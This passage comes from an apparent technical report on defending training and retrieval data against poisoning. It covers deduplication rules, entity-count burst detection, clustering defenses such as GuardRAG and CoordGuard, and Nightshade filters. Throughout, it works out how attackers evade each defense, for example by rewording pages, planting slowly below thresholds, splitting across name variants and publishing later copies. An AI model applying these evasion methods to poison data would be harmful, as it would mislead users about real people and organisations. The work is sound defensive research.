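In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) tested duplicate removal against another kind of targeted attack. They attacked image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other systems to classify. Each poisoned picture joined a target image to an image from the class that the attacker wanted the target mistaken for. An attacker with few images of that class has to repeat some combinations, and the developer can remove the repeats. The researchers considered this defense insufficient against an attacker with many images to choose from.

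An additional filter grouped the remaining pictures by their pixels and removed the four tightest groups. It worked when the attacker used whole images, but it missed nearly all the poison when the attacker randomly cropped each image before joining the crops.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacked retrieval, in which a model looks up images and text in a database when it answers a question. The attack planted five image-text pairs for each target question, all with the same image in one version and with varied images in the other. The defense computed an exact hash of every image and removed pairs with repeated images. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on two sets of questions.

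| Attack | Question set | No defense | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image repeated | InfoSeek | 98% | 54% |
| Same image repeated | OVEN | 96% | 78% |
| Varied images | InfoSeek | 94% | 94% |
| Varied images | OVEN | 88% | 88% |

Removing duplicates had no effect on the varied images. When the attack repeated a single image, removing duplicates left one pair, which was still enough to make the model give the attacker's answer more than half the time. An attacker could also avoid exact hash matches by changing one pixel in each copy.

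These results are only indirect evidence about training generative models. An encoder doesn't generate text or images, and the retrieval attack doesn't change the model's training. Graf and colleagues measured whether comments survived deduplication, but not how deduplication affected a trained model. A direct test would plant both identical and reworded pages about many obscure subjects, then train one model on the data before deduplication and another on the data after it. The reworded pages would probably keep most of their effect, since the software would remove almost none of them.

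### Honest pages that look like copies

Coverage of a rare subject often consists of copies. Suppose that 8 of the clinic's 10 honest pages carry the same news agency story. Deduplication leaves 3 honest pages but misses the 250 false ones because they are reworded, so the false share rises from 96.2% to 98.8%. In one sense the deleted copies added no evidence, because they all came from one source. But models recall facts better when more documents contain them, and fewer documents now contain the honest account.

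A worse problem is that MinHash can treat pages about different subjects as duplicates. In a directory of 1,000 clinics, for example, each page might have 300 words, of which only 20, in four blocks of five, are specific to the clinic. Any two pages would then have an overlap of 78% and an 88% chance of matching. If matches are clustered transitively, nearly all 1,000 pages would end up in one cluster, and the software would keep only one of them. Checking edit distance might not prevent this, because any two pages still have 93% of their words in common. A deleted page may be a tenth of everything written about a small clinic, whereas a large company would lose very little if one directory entry were removed.

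Too much deduplication can also hurt average performance. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens but barely improved their test models. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the data they kept was worse than the 90% they removed. The kept text had more advertising, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. They got better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

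Most of the benefit of deduplication appears to come from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and removing clusters of fewer than about 100 may do harm. Most legitimate duplicates about a rare subject are probably in clusters this small. A developer who removed only the very large clusters would keep these duplicates, but would also leave 250 identical false pages in the training set.

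Deduplicating each snapshot separately also lets a page that stays online enter the dataset once per snapshot, which can help a rare subject if its honest pages are older than the attacker's. Suppose 20 snapshots include the clinic's 10 honest pages, but only the last 2 include the attacker's 250 reworded pages. The honest pages count 200 times and the attacker's count 500 times, so the attacker's share is 71%, compared with 96% after deduplicating across all snapshots. This doesn't help a clinic that opened last month, and the benefit shrinks if the attacker leaves the false pages online for years.

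Developers still disagree about how much to deduplicate. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes near-duplicates across two Common Crawl snapshots together. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained on its data averaged 48.53 on tests, compared with 48.05 for one trained on FineWeb. The two datasets were also filtered differently, so the small gain may have nothing to do with deduplication. These comparisons use general tests, which don't measure whether a model learned more or less about rare subjects.

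### Which copy survives

When a cluster contains both honest and planted pages, the rule for choosing which page to keep can matter more than the method of finding duplicates. Suppose an attacker copies each of the clinic's 10 pages once and changes only the sentence about its license. Each honest page then forms a cluster with its altered copy. The table covers the case where the software finds all 10 pairs and the crawler collected the altered copies after the originals.

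| Rule | Honest pages left | Planted pages left | Local poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Keep one at random | 5 on average | 5 on average | 50% on average |
| Keep the most recent | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Keep the oldest | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | None left |

Keeping a random copy, as FineWeb does, leaves the expected poison share unchanged but halves the number of clean pages. The Olmo pipeline keeps the most recently crawled near-duplicate, which doubles the poison share, so deduplication would do more harm than good in that case. Keeping the oldest copy stops the attack, but the model would then learn the clinic's old opening hours and miss an honest notice that it had moved.

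Beam's developers rank documents by source priority and then by quality. This should protect a newspaper article from an altered copy on an unknown site, but it protects a neighborhood blog less, because the blog may rank no higher than the attacker's site. For identical code files, they keep the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity. The choice between identical copies doesn't change the text, but it affects the provenance record. If that record lists an attacker's site as the source of an honest page, a later rule that distrusts the site will remove the honest text.

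Deleting every copy of a duplicated page removes all 250 identical false pages, whereas keeping one copy leaves a false page behind. But deleting every copy also removes the news agency story about the clinic, and it lets an attacker remove an honest page by copying it, since both copies are then deleted. If an attacker copied ten honest pages this way, the model would read only a single false page about the clinic.

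Debenedetti and colleagues show that outsiders can exploit this kind of dependence between examples to uncover private information, in this case whether a particular picture was in an image classifier's training set. They added an identical picture with the wrong label, then tested whether the classifier had learned that label. If it hadn't, deduplication had probably deleted both pictures, which would mean the original was in the training set. When the developer deleted every copy, the attack identified 99.6% of the pictures in the training set, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without deduplication, the best attack they tested identified 30.5%.

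When the developer kept one copy of each exact duplicate, the figure fell to 45.6%, because the planted copy was sometimes the one kept. But with near-duplicates, the attack reached 96.0% even though the developer kept one picture from each group. The researchers planted eight altered pictures that each resembled the original but not one another, so the software grouped them together only if the original was present.

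The researchers still recommend deduplication, because models leak far more private information when their training data contains duplicates. The case is less one-sided for poisoning, but deduplication is probably still worth keeping because it makes the easiest attack useless. When choosing which copy to keep, a developer should use a rule that an attacker can't satisfy just by publishing later. Keeping both pages when they differ on a name, number or negation would be safer still, although the software would need to detect such differences.

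### Extra weight for text found often

Some recent pipelines remove duplicates and then put part of the repetition back, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) call *rehydration* in *FineWeb2*. They record how many documents were in each cluster of duplicates and train on the surviving copy more than once if clusters of that size tend to contain good text, which they judge by how often their quality filters remove documents from those clusters. In tests on nine languages, rehydration improved the models' average scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

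This makes sense on average, because people copy and preserve useful text. But a planted page gets the same extra weight as any other text with the same number of copies. Penedo and colleagues also describe an earlier schedule by Tang and colleagues (2024) with fixed repetition counts. It repeats a text 3 times if the text had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times if it had 6 to 100, 8 times if it had 101 to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. The next table applies this schedule to the clinic, again with 10 honest pages that each appear once.

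| How the attacker uses 250 pages | Share after deduplication | Share with the extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 text, 250 copies | 9.1% | 44.4% |
| 20 texts, 12 or 13 copies each | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 125 texts, 2 copies each | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| 250 texts, 1 copy each | 96.2% | 96.2% |

The schedule undoes much of the protection against identical copies. An attacker who publishes 125 texts twice gets a higher share than without deduplication, because each pair of identical pages counts as three.

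*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a dataset of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters proportionally more weight but caps the weight of very large ones, which are often spam or boilerplate. Such a cap helps the clinic only if 250 copies count as a very large cluster, and they don't on the web as a whole, where some clusters contain hundreds of thousands of documents. A cap of one would suit a clinic with 10 honest pages better, but setting it would require an estimate of how many pages the clinic normally has.

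Deduplication counts copies of a text and doesn't estimate how many documents cover a concept, so it isn't a frequency-aware defense. It treats 250 identical pages the same way whether their subject normally has 10 pages or 100,000. If the 250 pages are all worded differently, it counts one copy of each.

The counts would still be useful to a defender. The Portuguese dataset's software can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size, so users can decide for themselves what to do with it. If the developer also keeps the web address and date of each copy, it can compare a story that 40 newspapers ran over several years with a page that appeared 250 times on two new sites in one week. The number of copies alone can't distinguish honest syndication from a planted campaign, but the developer can use it to choose which pages to check. Deleting the copies without recording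 their number destroys this evidence, and the one false page left looks like any other page about the clinic.

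## Detecting a sudden cluster of documents about one entity

If a clinic normally has 25 web pages and the next crawl finds 325, something unusual has probably happened. Deduplication would miss the increase if no two of the new pages shared a sentence, but a developer who knows the clinic's usual page count could spot it. This defense uses an entity's frequency more directly than any other.

A detector of this kind would work in four steps:

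1. Link each document to the entities it mentions.
2. Estimate how many documents each entity normally has.
3. Flag any entity whose count has grown abnormally.
4. Check whether the new documents resemble each other in wording, claim, source and date.

No published study seems to have tested the whole sequence on a pretraining corpus. Shan and colleagues tested a simple version of the third step on image data, and several retrieval studies have tested something like the fourth.

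### Counting documents about an entity

Entity linking software finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a reference list, using the surrounding words to choose between entries with the same name. The developer has to decide what counts as a document about an entity. Counting only documents that are mainly about the entity would miss a planted comment about the clinic under an article on gardening, while counting every mention would catch the comment but also include every directory page that lists the clinic's address. For images, the caption usually supplies the name.

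The developer can estimate a normal count from earlier snapshots of the crawl, adjusting for their size. If a snapshot has 20% more pages than usual, it should also have about 20% more pages about the clinic. The counts should come from the data before deduplication.

One snapshot gives only a rough estimate of how many documents usually mention a rare entity, because the count might be 18 one month and 31 the next. This imprecision matters less when the attacker plants hundreds of pages.

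### Nightshade's frequency test

Shan and colleagues considered frequency monitoring possible only if the mix of concepts in the training data stays fixed. In practice, the mix changes with the news, trends and the country the data comes from. They therefore tested the ideal case, in which the mix is fixed and concept counts vary only by chance.

The researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 items each from LAION-5B, a public set of image-text pairs, and repeated this ten times. On average, the frequency of more than 19.2% of concepts differed by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned images to the data for the model they trained from scratch changed the concept's frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the attacked concepts. An alarm set at 30% would therefore miss more than nine in ten of these attacks and flag about a fifth of clean concepts.

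We can infer little about the rarest concepts from this result. Adding 300 images increases a concept's image count by less than 30% only if it already has more than 1,000, so over 91% of the attacked concepts must have had at least that many. This is consistent with the reported average of 2,260 related clean images, which 300 more would increase by 13%. For a concept with 50 clean images, the same addition would increase the count by 600%.

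A single 30% limit for every concept also makes poor use of the counts. If a concept appears about 50 times in each sample, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 10, or 20% of the count, so a gap of over 30% is fairly common. With 1,000 appearances, the standard deviation is about 45, or 4.5%, and chance almost never produces such a gap. The concepts that varied so much were therefore probably rare, while nearly all the attacked concepts were common.

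If counts varied only by chance, adding 300 images to 1,000 would be a change of nearly 7 standard deviations, and adding them to 2,260 would be a change of about 4.5. A limit based on each concept's count could then have caught many of the attacks. This comparison is rough because the poisoned images were added to a million pairs from a different dataset, Conceptual Captions. The more serious obstacle is that real interest in a concept also changes.

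### Growth in standard deviations

Suppose that a snapshot normally has *L* documents about an entity. If chance alone decided which pages the crawler found, the variance of the count would be about *L*. Now suppose that interest in the entity also rises and falls, typically by 30%. That adds (0.3*L*)² to the variance:

variance = L + 0.09 L²

The 30% is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the real figure from past snapshots. The table shows how visible 300 planted documents would be under this formula, and the most an attacker could plant without triggering an alarm set at 3.09 standard deviations. A count that follows a bell curve exceeds that level by chance 0.1% of the time.

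| Normal count | Standard deviation | 300 planted documents, in standard deviations | Most that an attacker can plant unnoticed | Local poison share at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 33 | 28 | 53% |
| 100 | 32 | 9.5 | 98 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 302 | 1.0 | 932 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3,002 | 0.1 | 9,275 | 48% |

For an entity with 25 documents, the attack is easy to detect. Even if the developer estimated the normal count from a single earlier snapshot, the increase would be about 24 standard deviations. For an entity with 10,000 documents, the same attack falls within ordinary variation, but it makes up only 3% of the training documents about that entity. The detector therefore works best where the planted documents do the most damage, whereas most of the defenses covered so far work worst there.

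The last column is less encouraging, because an attacker who knows the limit can still supply about half of the documents, whatever the normal count. Nightshade needed only about 2% of the clean count, so this limit would not stop it in a model trained from scratch. The small absolute number may help more with language models. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few, and the limit for a clinic with 25 pages is 28. But those experiments tested only backdoors, and no one has measured whether 28 documents would be enough to teach a model a false claim about a clinic.

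Each new batch of data also needs its own count. Within one of Nightshade's updates, which has roughly 100 clean pictures of dogs, 300 poisoned ones would raise the count by 9.5 standard deviations, and even 100 would raise it by 3.2, just over the limit. The same attack would go undetected if the developer counted all the dog pictures the model had ever seen.

Counting documents per entity can still miss an attack on one narrow fact. If only two or three of the clinic's 25 pages mention its license, five planted pages about the license would outnumber them but raise the clinic's total by only about half a standard deviation. A detector could count documents per claim instead, but it would then have to track far more counts, most of them close to zero.

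### Wording, claim, source and date

A jump in the count only shows the developer where to look. The developer then compares the new documents with each other, but genuine bursts of coverage can look very similar to planted ones. Suppose a news agency reports a fire at the clinic and 40 newspapers print the story. The table compares this case with two attacks.

| Check | 250 reworded pages on 2 new sites | 250 reworded comments on 250 old sites | 40 newspapers report a fire |
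|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Different | Different | Nearly identical |
| Claim | The same | The same | The same |
| Source | 2 unknown sites | 250 unrelated sites | 40 established newspapers |
| Date | Within a month | Within a month | Within a day |

MinHash would flag the newspapers but miss both attacks. The newspapers, the two new sites and the comments all repeat one claim within a short time, so that pattern doesn't distinguish them. Checking the source separates the newspapers from the two new sites, but it doesn't expose the comments, which Graf and colleagues designed to spread over many ordinary websites.

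The software has to recognize the same claim when it is worded differently. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which finds the words in each document that most influence a language model's answer to a question, then keeps the phrases that recur in several documents. It repeats the test with those phrases and raises an alert if influential words still recur. This could connect 250 differently worded pages that name the same false owner. It would also connect pages that name the real owner, so the developer would need to check whether the shared claim is new and whether older pages contradict it.

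The time when the crawler first fetched a page is better evidence of when the page appeared than the date printed on it, since an attacker can print any date. The crawler's record would not reveal a new comment on an old page unless the developer had kept an earlier copy to compare.

A developer can learn more about sources by comparing them across several entities. Researchers who study influence campaigns on social media often look for accounts that repeatedly post the same material within a short time of each other. A developer could do the same with websites. If two sites both write about one obscure clinic in the same week, it may be a coincidence. If they also cover 30 other obscure subjects at the same time as each other, one person probably runs both. This method would not catch an attacker with a single target.

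### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is an example of coordinated publishing. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counted more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. All of them are republished from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes the pages as "largely identical" and argues that the network appears designed to flood language models. The website Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported that the network grew from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000.

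Growth on that scale is easy to see if you count articles per site. It would be much harder to see if you count articles about a subject like the war in Ukraine, which already has an enormous number. But for a local official with 25 pages, one article on each of the 88 sites would be a jump of nearly 10 standard deviations. Versions in different languages would share almost no wording, so the developer would have to compare their claims and sources.

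The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the network by its web addresses (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They could do this because investigators had already identified the sites, but this method can't remove a network that nobody has exposed yet.

### News events and new products

The most common reason for a sudden rise in documents about an entity is that something has happened to it. The number of pages about a small town may go from 25 to 2,000 after a flood. These are also the events developers most want a new model to know about.

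Jon Kleinberg's 2002 burst-detection algorithm can help describe a sudden cluster of documents. It models a stream of documents as switching between a normal rate and higher rates, and adds a penalty for each move to a higher rate so that a brief random peak doesn't count as a burst. The results would show the developer when a burst began and ended, and so which pages to compare, but not whether those pages were written in good faith.

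New products and organizations have no history, so their normal count is zero and the formula above would flag the first legitimate page as an anomaly. The developer could estimate a baseline from similar entities, but coverage of new products varies so much that the estimate would be weak. If some new phones get 50 pages and others get 50,000, 300 planted pages about a new phone would not stand out. An attacker who publishes first can also set the baseline. Backdoor triggers usually have no history either, and a trigger may not be the name of anything in the reference list.

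### Slow planting

An attacker can stay below the limit by adding pages gradually. If the detector always compares a snapshot with the one before it, the planted pages become part of the next baseline. Starting from 25 pages, an attacker who stays just under 3.09 standard deviations each time could raise the count to 53, 107, 211 and then 411, planting over 380 pages in four snapshots without triggering an alarm.

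Comparing every snapshot with an older, fixed baseline would prevent this. A standard tool from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum, goes further by adding up small increases. After each snapshot with a count of *x*, the running total *S* becomes

S = max(0, previous S + x − L − k)

where *k* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. A common choice is to set *k* at half a standard deviation and the alarm at five. For the clinic, *k* would be about 4.5 and the alarm would go off above 45. Suppose that an attacker plants 20 pages and leaves them online. The increase is only 2.2 standard deviations, too small for the ordinary limit. But each snapshot adds 15.5 to the running total, so the alarm goes off at the third.

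Permanent legitimate growth also triggers the alarm. For example, a clinic that opens a second branch and keeps 20 more pages would trigger it at the third snapshot. The method also cannot detect pages that the attacker planted before the developer measured the baseline.

### Names with several forms

Everything above assumes that the software assigns each page to the right entity. Suppose 30 clinics called St. Mary's have 25 pages each, and the software treats them as one entity with 750 pages. A 300-page attack on one clinic would then produce a spike of 1.3 standard deviations instead of 33.

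The opposite error can be just as useful to an attacker. If the software treats "St. Mary's Clinic", "Saint Mary's" and "SMC" as separate entities, the attacker can spread 300 pages over 30 unusual forms of the name, 10 pages each. None of these forms has a baseline, and a language model may still connect them to the clinic.

These errors are probably most common for obscure entities. A famous company has a detailed entry in any reference list, with its other names and a description that distinguishes it from similarly named companies. A local clinic may have no entry, so the detector wouldn't monitor it. The developer could automatically create entries for names that recur in the crawl, but this would likely introduce more merging and splitting errors.

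### A thousand false alarms

A detector that monitors many entities produces many false alarms even if its false positive rate is low. With a million entities and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it produces about 1,000 false alarms per snapshot. If attackers have targeted ten of the entities and the detector catches them all, only about 1% of the alarms are real.

For rare entities, a stricter limit weakens the defense only a little. If counts followed a bell curve, raising the limit from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to about one. The most that an attacker could plant about a clinic with 25 pages would rise only from 28 to 43, far below 300. Real counts have more extreme highs than a bell curve predicts, so the real number of false alarms would be higher. Floods, fires and product launches would also still cause alarms, because they can push counts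 above any reasonable limit.

People could review a thousand alarms per snapshot, which would take one person about four weeks at ten minutes each. Manual review becomes impractical if the detector covers hundreds of millions of entities or every claim about them.

The developer's response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Deleting everything about the clinic would remove its 25 older pages along with the new ones. It is safer to keep the older pages and hold back the new ones until someone has checked them, but then the model may miss a true and important change. An attacker could cause this deliberately. For example, the owner of a clinic that has lost its license could publish 300 meaningless pages about it to trigger the alarm and delay the honest reports.

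### Tight groups among retrieved passages

Most experimental evidence for checking whether documents resemble each other comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages before it answers. An attacker can plant several passages that support the same false answer, so the defenses look for passages whose embeddings are unusually close together.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates. It then measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances, and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap, if it isn't too large, becomes the cutoff for grouping passages. Among groups of three or more passages, GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score, which combines size, closeness to the question, and compactness.

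In 862 of the 900 cases examined, all the retrieved poisoned passages fell into one cluster. In 896, the poisoned passages were closer to each other, on average, than to the honest ones. The cases covered three attacks, three sets of questions and up to five retrieved poisoned passages per question. With one of the attacks, undefended Llama-2-13B gave the attacker's answer 77% to 87% of the time, and GuardRAG lowered this to between 2% and 8%.

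These attacks were not designed to avoid forming a cluster. Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see the defense's output, wrote 15 candidate passages for each question, and picked five that were less concentrated. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) describes a similar defense, CoordGuard. For each pair of passages, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. It links two passages if this score is unusually high for that question, and linked passages form groups. CoordGuard then picks the group with the highest combined score for internal similarity, relevance and size. In one mode it always removes this group, and in another it removes the group only if its score is higher than normal for honest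 passages.

The main experiment planted three passages for each question, and the model read five passages for each question. The experiment measured attack success on the questions where at least one planted passage reached the model.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Two defenses that rely on agreement between passages | 51.2% | 21.6% |
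| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, removing only unusual groups | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The defenses that relied on agreement between passages hardly helped, because the planted passages agreed with each other. This is direct evidence that counting agreeing passages is dangerous without checking that they are independent. *TRIS* (2026) describes a retrieval defense whose first stage does nearly the opposite of CoordGuard, keeping the largest cluster of passages and dropping the rest. That is reasonable when most retrieved passages are honest, but if a clinic has 25 honest pages and 300 planted ones, the largest cluster is probably the attacker's.

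CoordGuard can find a group only when there are at least two planted passages. In an experiment that held the question and the honest passages fixed, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage and 6.7% with two. Supporting the same false answer with different reasons did not help the attacker, because the three passages each had to discuss the subject of the question and so still formed a group.

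### Honest documents also form clusters

Legitimate passages about one entity also repeat its name, location and basic facts, so they too lie close together. Li and colleagues call this "benign co-relevance", and it explains why CoordGuard's accuracy fell so far without an attack. In the mode that always removes a group if it finds one, CoordGuard removed a group for 90% of clean questions.

CoordGuard lowered accuracy mainly on questions with little evidence. In 80% of the clean questions where accuracy fell, it had removed every supporting passage. Only 1% involved near-duplicates, so better deduplication would not have helped. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, CoordGuard lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that the damage depends on how the legitimate evidence is spread out.

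GuardRAG has the same weakness. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages and no poison, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the defense removed more than a third of the honest passages. In one of their examples, the question was which county contains Macungie, a small borough in Pennsylvania. The search returned five planted passages placing it in Montgomery County, four honest ones placing it in Lehigh County, and an apartment listing. GuardRAG put the first nine in one cluster and removed them all. The model still answered correctly, but it must have relied on its training, because only the apartment listing was left. If an attacker had also poisoned the training data, the model might have had no correct information to use.

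The closeness of document embeddings alone doesn't separate legitimate groups of documents from planted ones very well. Li and colleagues tested seven embedding models, which scored between 0.66 and 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With its alarm set to go off for about 10% of clean questions, CoordGuard acted on only 51% of the attacked ones. At a 10% false positive rate, checking a million clean entities would produce 100,000 false alarms.

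Replacing the removed passages with others from further down the search results recovered much of the loss. On the clean questions where CoordGuard had removed an honest group, this raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9%. It worked because the database contained more honest passages, but the replacements would soon run out for a clinic with only ten pages about it.

### Scanning a whole collection

The closest thing to a test on training data is *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scanned an entire retrieval database for planted documents before anyone used it. The method links each document to its ten most similar ones and keeps only links whose strength is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. It then flags any set of three or more documents that all link to each other.

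Across six databases, the method wrongly flagged about 1.9% of clean documents on average. It missed 5.7% of the poisoned documents from one version of the PoisonedRAG attack and 34.2% from another, which optimized each document separately and so made them less alike.

When planted documents are rare, an average false positive rate of 1.9% can still mean that most flagged documents are honest. One of the databases had 2.68 million honest documents and 500 planted ones. Against the first version of the PoisonedRAG attack, the method caught about 450 planted documents and wrongly flagged about 48,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents were malicious. At the average rate, filtering the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo team had left after deduplication would remove about 180 million honest ones.

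Jin and colleagues found that these errors barely affected answer quality, because other documents in the database contained the same information. That result is an average, and it depends on redundancy that rare subjects lack. Three legitimate pages about the clinic are enough to form a flagged set if they resemble each other, and there may be no fourth page with the same facts.

The method also doesn't account for how many documents an entity normally has or when they appeared. Adding this information could reduce the damage to rare subjects. The detector could first look for abnormal growth, then compare documents only for the entities that had grown, and it could exempt every page crawled before the growth began. In the Macungie example, the four honest passages would have survived if they were older than the planted ones. No one has tested this combination, and it would still misjudge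 some honest news.

Results from one document collection may not carry over to another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports exploratory tests of five methods for detecting poisoned documents in retrieval, including one that looks for documents that appear together unusually often. The poison was harder to detect in some collections than in others, depending on their subject. A word like "injection" is unusual in a general collection but ordinary in one about computer security, so a filter for rare words behaves differently in each, and a pretraining corpus contains both kinds of text.

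Searches of pretraining data have so far looked for known material instead of unusual growth. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents for the output of public poisoning tools and of crawler traps, which feed endless generated pages to any program that collects web text. The search found one page from a crawler trap. This suggests that little of this material gets into pretraining data, but a search for known output would not find 300 ordinary-looking pages about a clinic.

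A proper test would use a series of past Common Crawl snapshots. Researchers could add between 10 and 300 false pages about each of several hundred entities, some all at once and others over many snapshots, and count how many the detector catches at each level of normal coverage. The unmodified snapshots would contain genuine clusters caused by floods, product launches and namesakes, which would allow the first measurement of the false positive rate. The most useful figure would be the number of honest pages about rare entities that the detector holds back for each planted page it stops.

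## Filtering suspicious samples one at a time

Monitoring the number of documents about each entity requires a list of entities and a history of counts. A simpler approach is to score each sample by itself and remove the most suspicious ones. This doesn't require identifying a sample's subject or counting the other samples that share it, so a developer can easily run the filter over a whole dataset. But the filter therefore treats one of a million pictures of dogs the same as one of forty pictures of a lighthouse.

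### Four methods against Nightshade

In 2023 and early 2024, Shan and colleagues tested four methods of this kind against Nightshade. They planted 300 poisoned images for each target concept and assumed that the developer knew how the attack worked, an assumption that favors the defense.

A loss filter removes samples that a model predicts badly. A text-to-image model trains by adding random noise to an image and predicting that noise using the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. If the caption mentions a dog but the model processes the image as a cat, the loss should be high. The researchers calculated each sample's loss with a clean model and removed the samples with the highest values.

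An alignment filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well a caption describes its image, and removes poor matches. Caption replacement discards every caption and has another model write new ones. If a planted picture of a cat has a caption about a dog, the new caption should mention a cat, which makes the pair harmless.

The last method uses gradients. A sample's gradient is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters during training. Poisoned samples should change the parameters in an unusual direction, so the researchers ran a standard outlier detector on the gradients of a dataset with 1% poison.

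The table gives the results, with each detector set to flag 10% of clean samples.

| Method | Nightshade images found | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47% | Under 5 points |
| Image-text alignment | 47% | Under 4 points |
| Replacement captions | Does not detect poison | Under 6 points |
| Gradient outliers | Under 32% | Not reported |

The alignment filter did much better against the crude attack, which uses wrong captions, catching 89% of those samples. Nightshade's captions match its pictures, and its pixel changes have little effect on an alignment model. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because an alignment model mainly captures the general content of a picture, while a text-to-image model also has to reproduce fine detail. A custom alignment model sensitive to the same changes might work better, but they left this to future work.

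Replacing the captions failed for a similar reason. The captioning model usually described a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog, so the picture ended up with its original label.

A captioning model that doesn't know a rare subject, such as a particular clinic, will probably describe a photograph of it as a brick building with a parking lot. Replacing the original captions with such descriptions would remove the clinic's name from the planted photographs, so they could no longer mislead the generative model about it. But it would also remove the name from the genuine photographs, so the model would never learn what the clinic looks like.

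The loss filter may have performed poorly partly because a sample's loss depends on how much noise the training process adds. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, measured the loss of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images at 21 noise levels. Every image had a high loss with almost no noise, because the model can't tell such faint noise from the picture, and a loss close to zero with very heavy noise. The poison raised the loss only at low to middle levels, so averaging over all levels would shrink the difference between clean and poisoned images. A filter could score samples only at those low to middle levels, but this may not help against Nightshade. The poison in that experiment was designed to maximize the loss, whereas Nightshade makes an image's features resemble those of another concept.

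### Removing half of the poison

A filter that catches 47% of 300 planted images leaves 159, and Nightshade can succeed with about 50. The filter would have to catch more than 83% to leave fewer than 50.

Even this may not be enough to protect image quality. Shan and colleagues asked people to rate a poisoned model's images that the automated classifier had judged correct. With only 25 poisoned samples in the training data, people considered just 40% of these images usable. Some showed the right animal with six legs, for example. Cutting 300 poisoned samples to fewer than 25 requires a filter that catches over 91% of them.

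As with text filters, an attacker can also compensate by publishing more poisoned images. If a filter's recall (the share of poison it finds) is 47%, the attacker needs to plant 566 images for 300 to survive.

What matters to the target is how the filter changes the local poison share. If it removes a fraction *r* of the planted samples and a fraction *f* of the honest ones about the same concept, the share becomes

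p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + c(1 − f))

The share falls only if *r* is greater than *f*. The table shows this for 300 planted samples and a recall of 47%.

| Honest samples | Honest samples removed | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 23.1% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.7% | 77.9% |
| 50 | 47% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 50 | 60% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

In the last row, the filter has removed 141 poisoned samples and left the concept in a worse position than before.

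### Fifty thousand false alarms

As with the detector for sudden clusters, most alarms are false when planted samples are rare. Suppose 300 of 500,000 samples are planted. A filter with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 141 of them but also flags about 50,000 of the 499,700 clean samples, so about 1 in 355 flagged samples is planted.

Shan and colleagues reported that 73% of the samples flagged by their loss filter were poisoned. With the filter's 47% recall and 10% false positive rate, that figure implies fewer than two clean samples for every poisoned one, while a real training set would have far more. The recall and false positive rate can carry over to a larger dataset, but the 73% can't, because it depends on the ratio of clean to poisoned samples.

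The filter is much more useful if the developer already suspects a particular concept, for instance because its number of samples has suddenly grown. Suppose the suspected concept has 1,300 samples, 300 of them planted.

| Samples filtered | Planted samples caught | False alarms | Flagged samples that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 | 141 | About 50,000 | 0.3% |
| The 1,300 about one concept | 141 | 100 | 59% |

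Narrowing the search still leaves 159 poisoned samples undetected, because the filter is no better at recognizing poison. But it produces fewer false alarms, so the developer can choose a stricter setting. Flagging half of the clean samples would mean 250,000 false alarms in the whole dataset but only 500 among the samples about this concept. People could check the flagged samples by eye and would find most of the mislabelled pictures, though they would probably miss Nightshade's poisoned ones.

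This calculation assumes that the filter wrongly flags 10% of the honest samples about every concept, which is unlikely to be true for rare concepts.

### Why rare samples look suspicious

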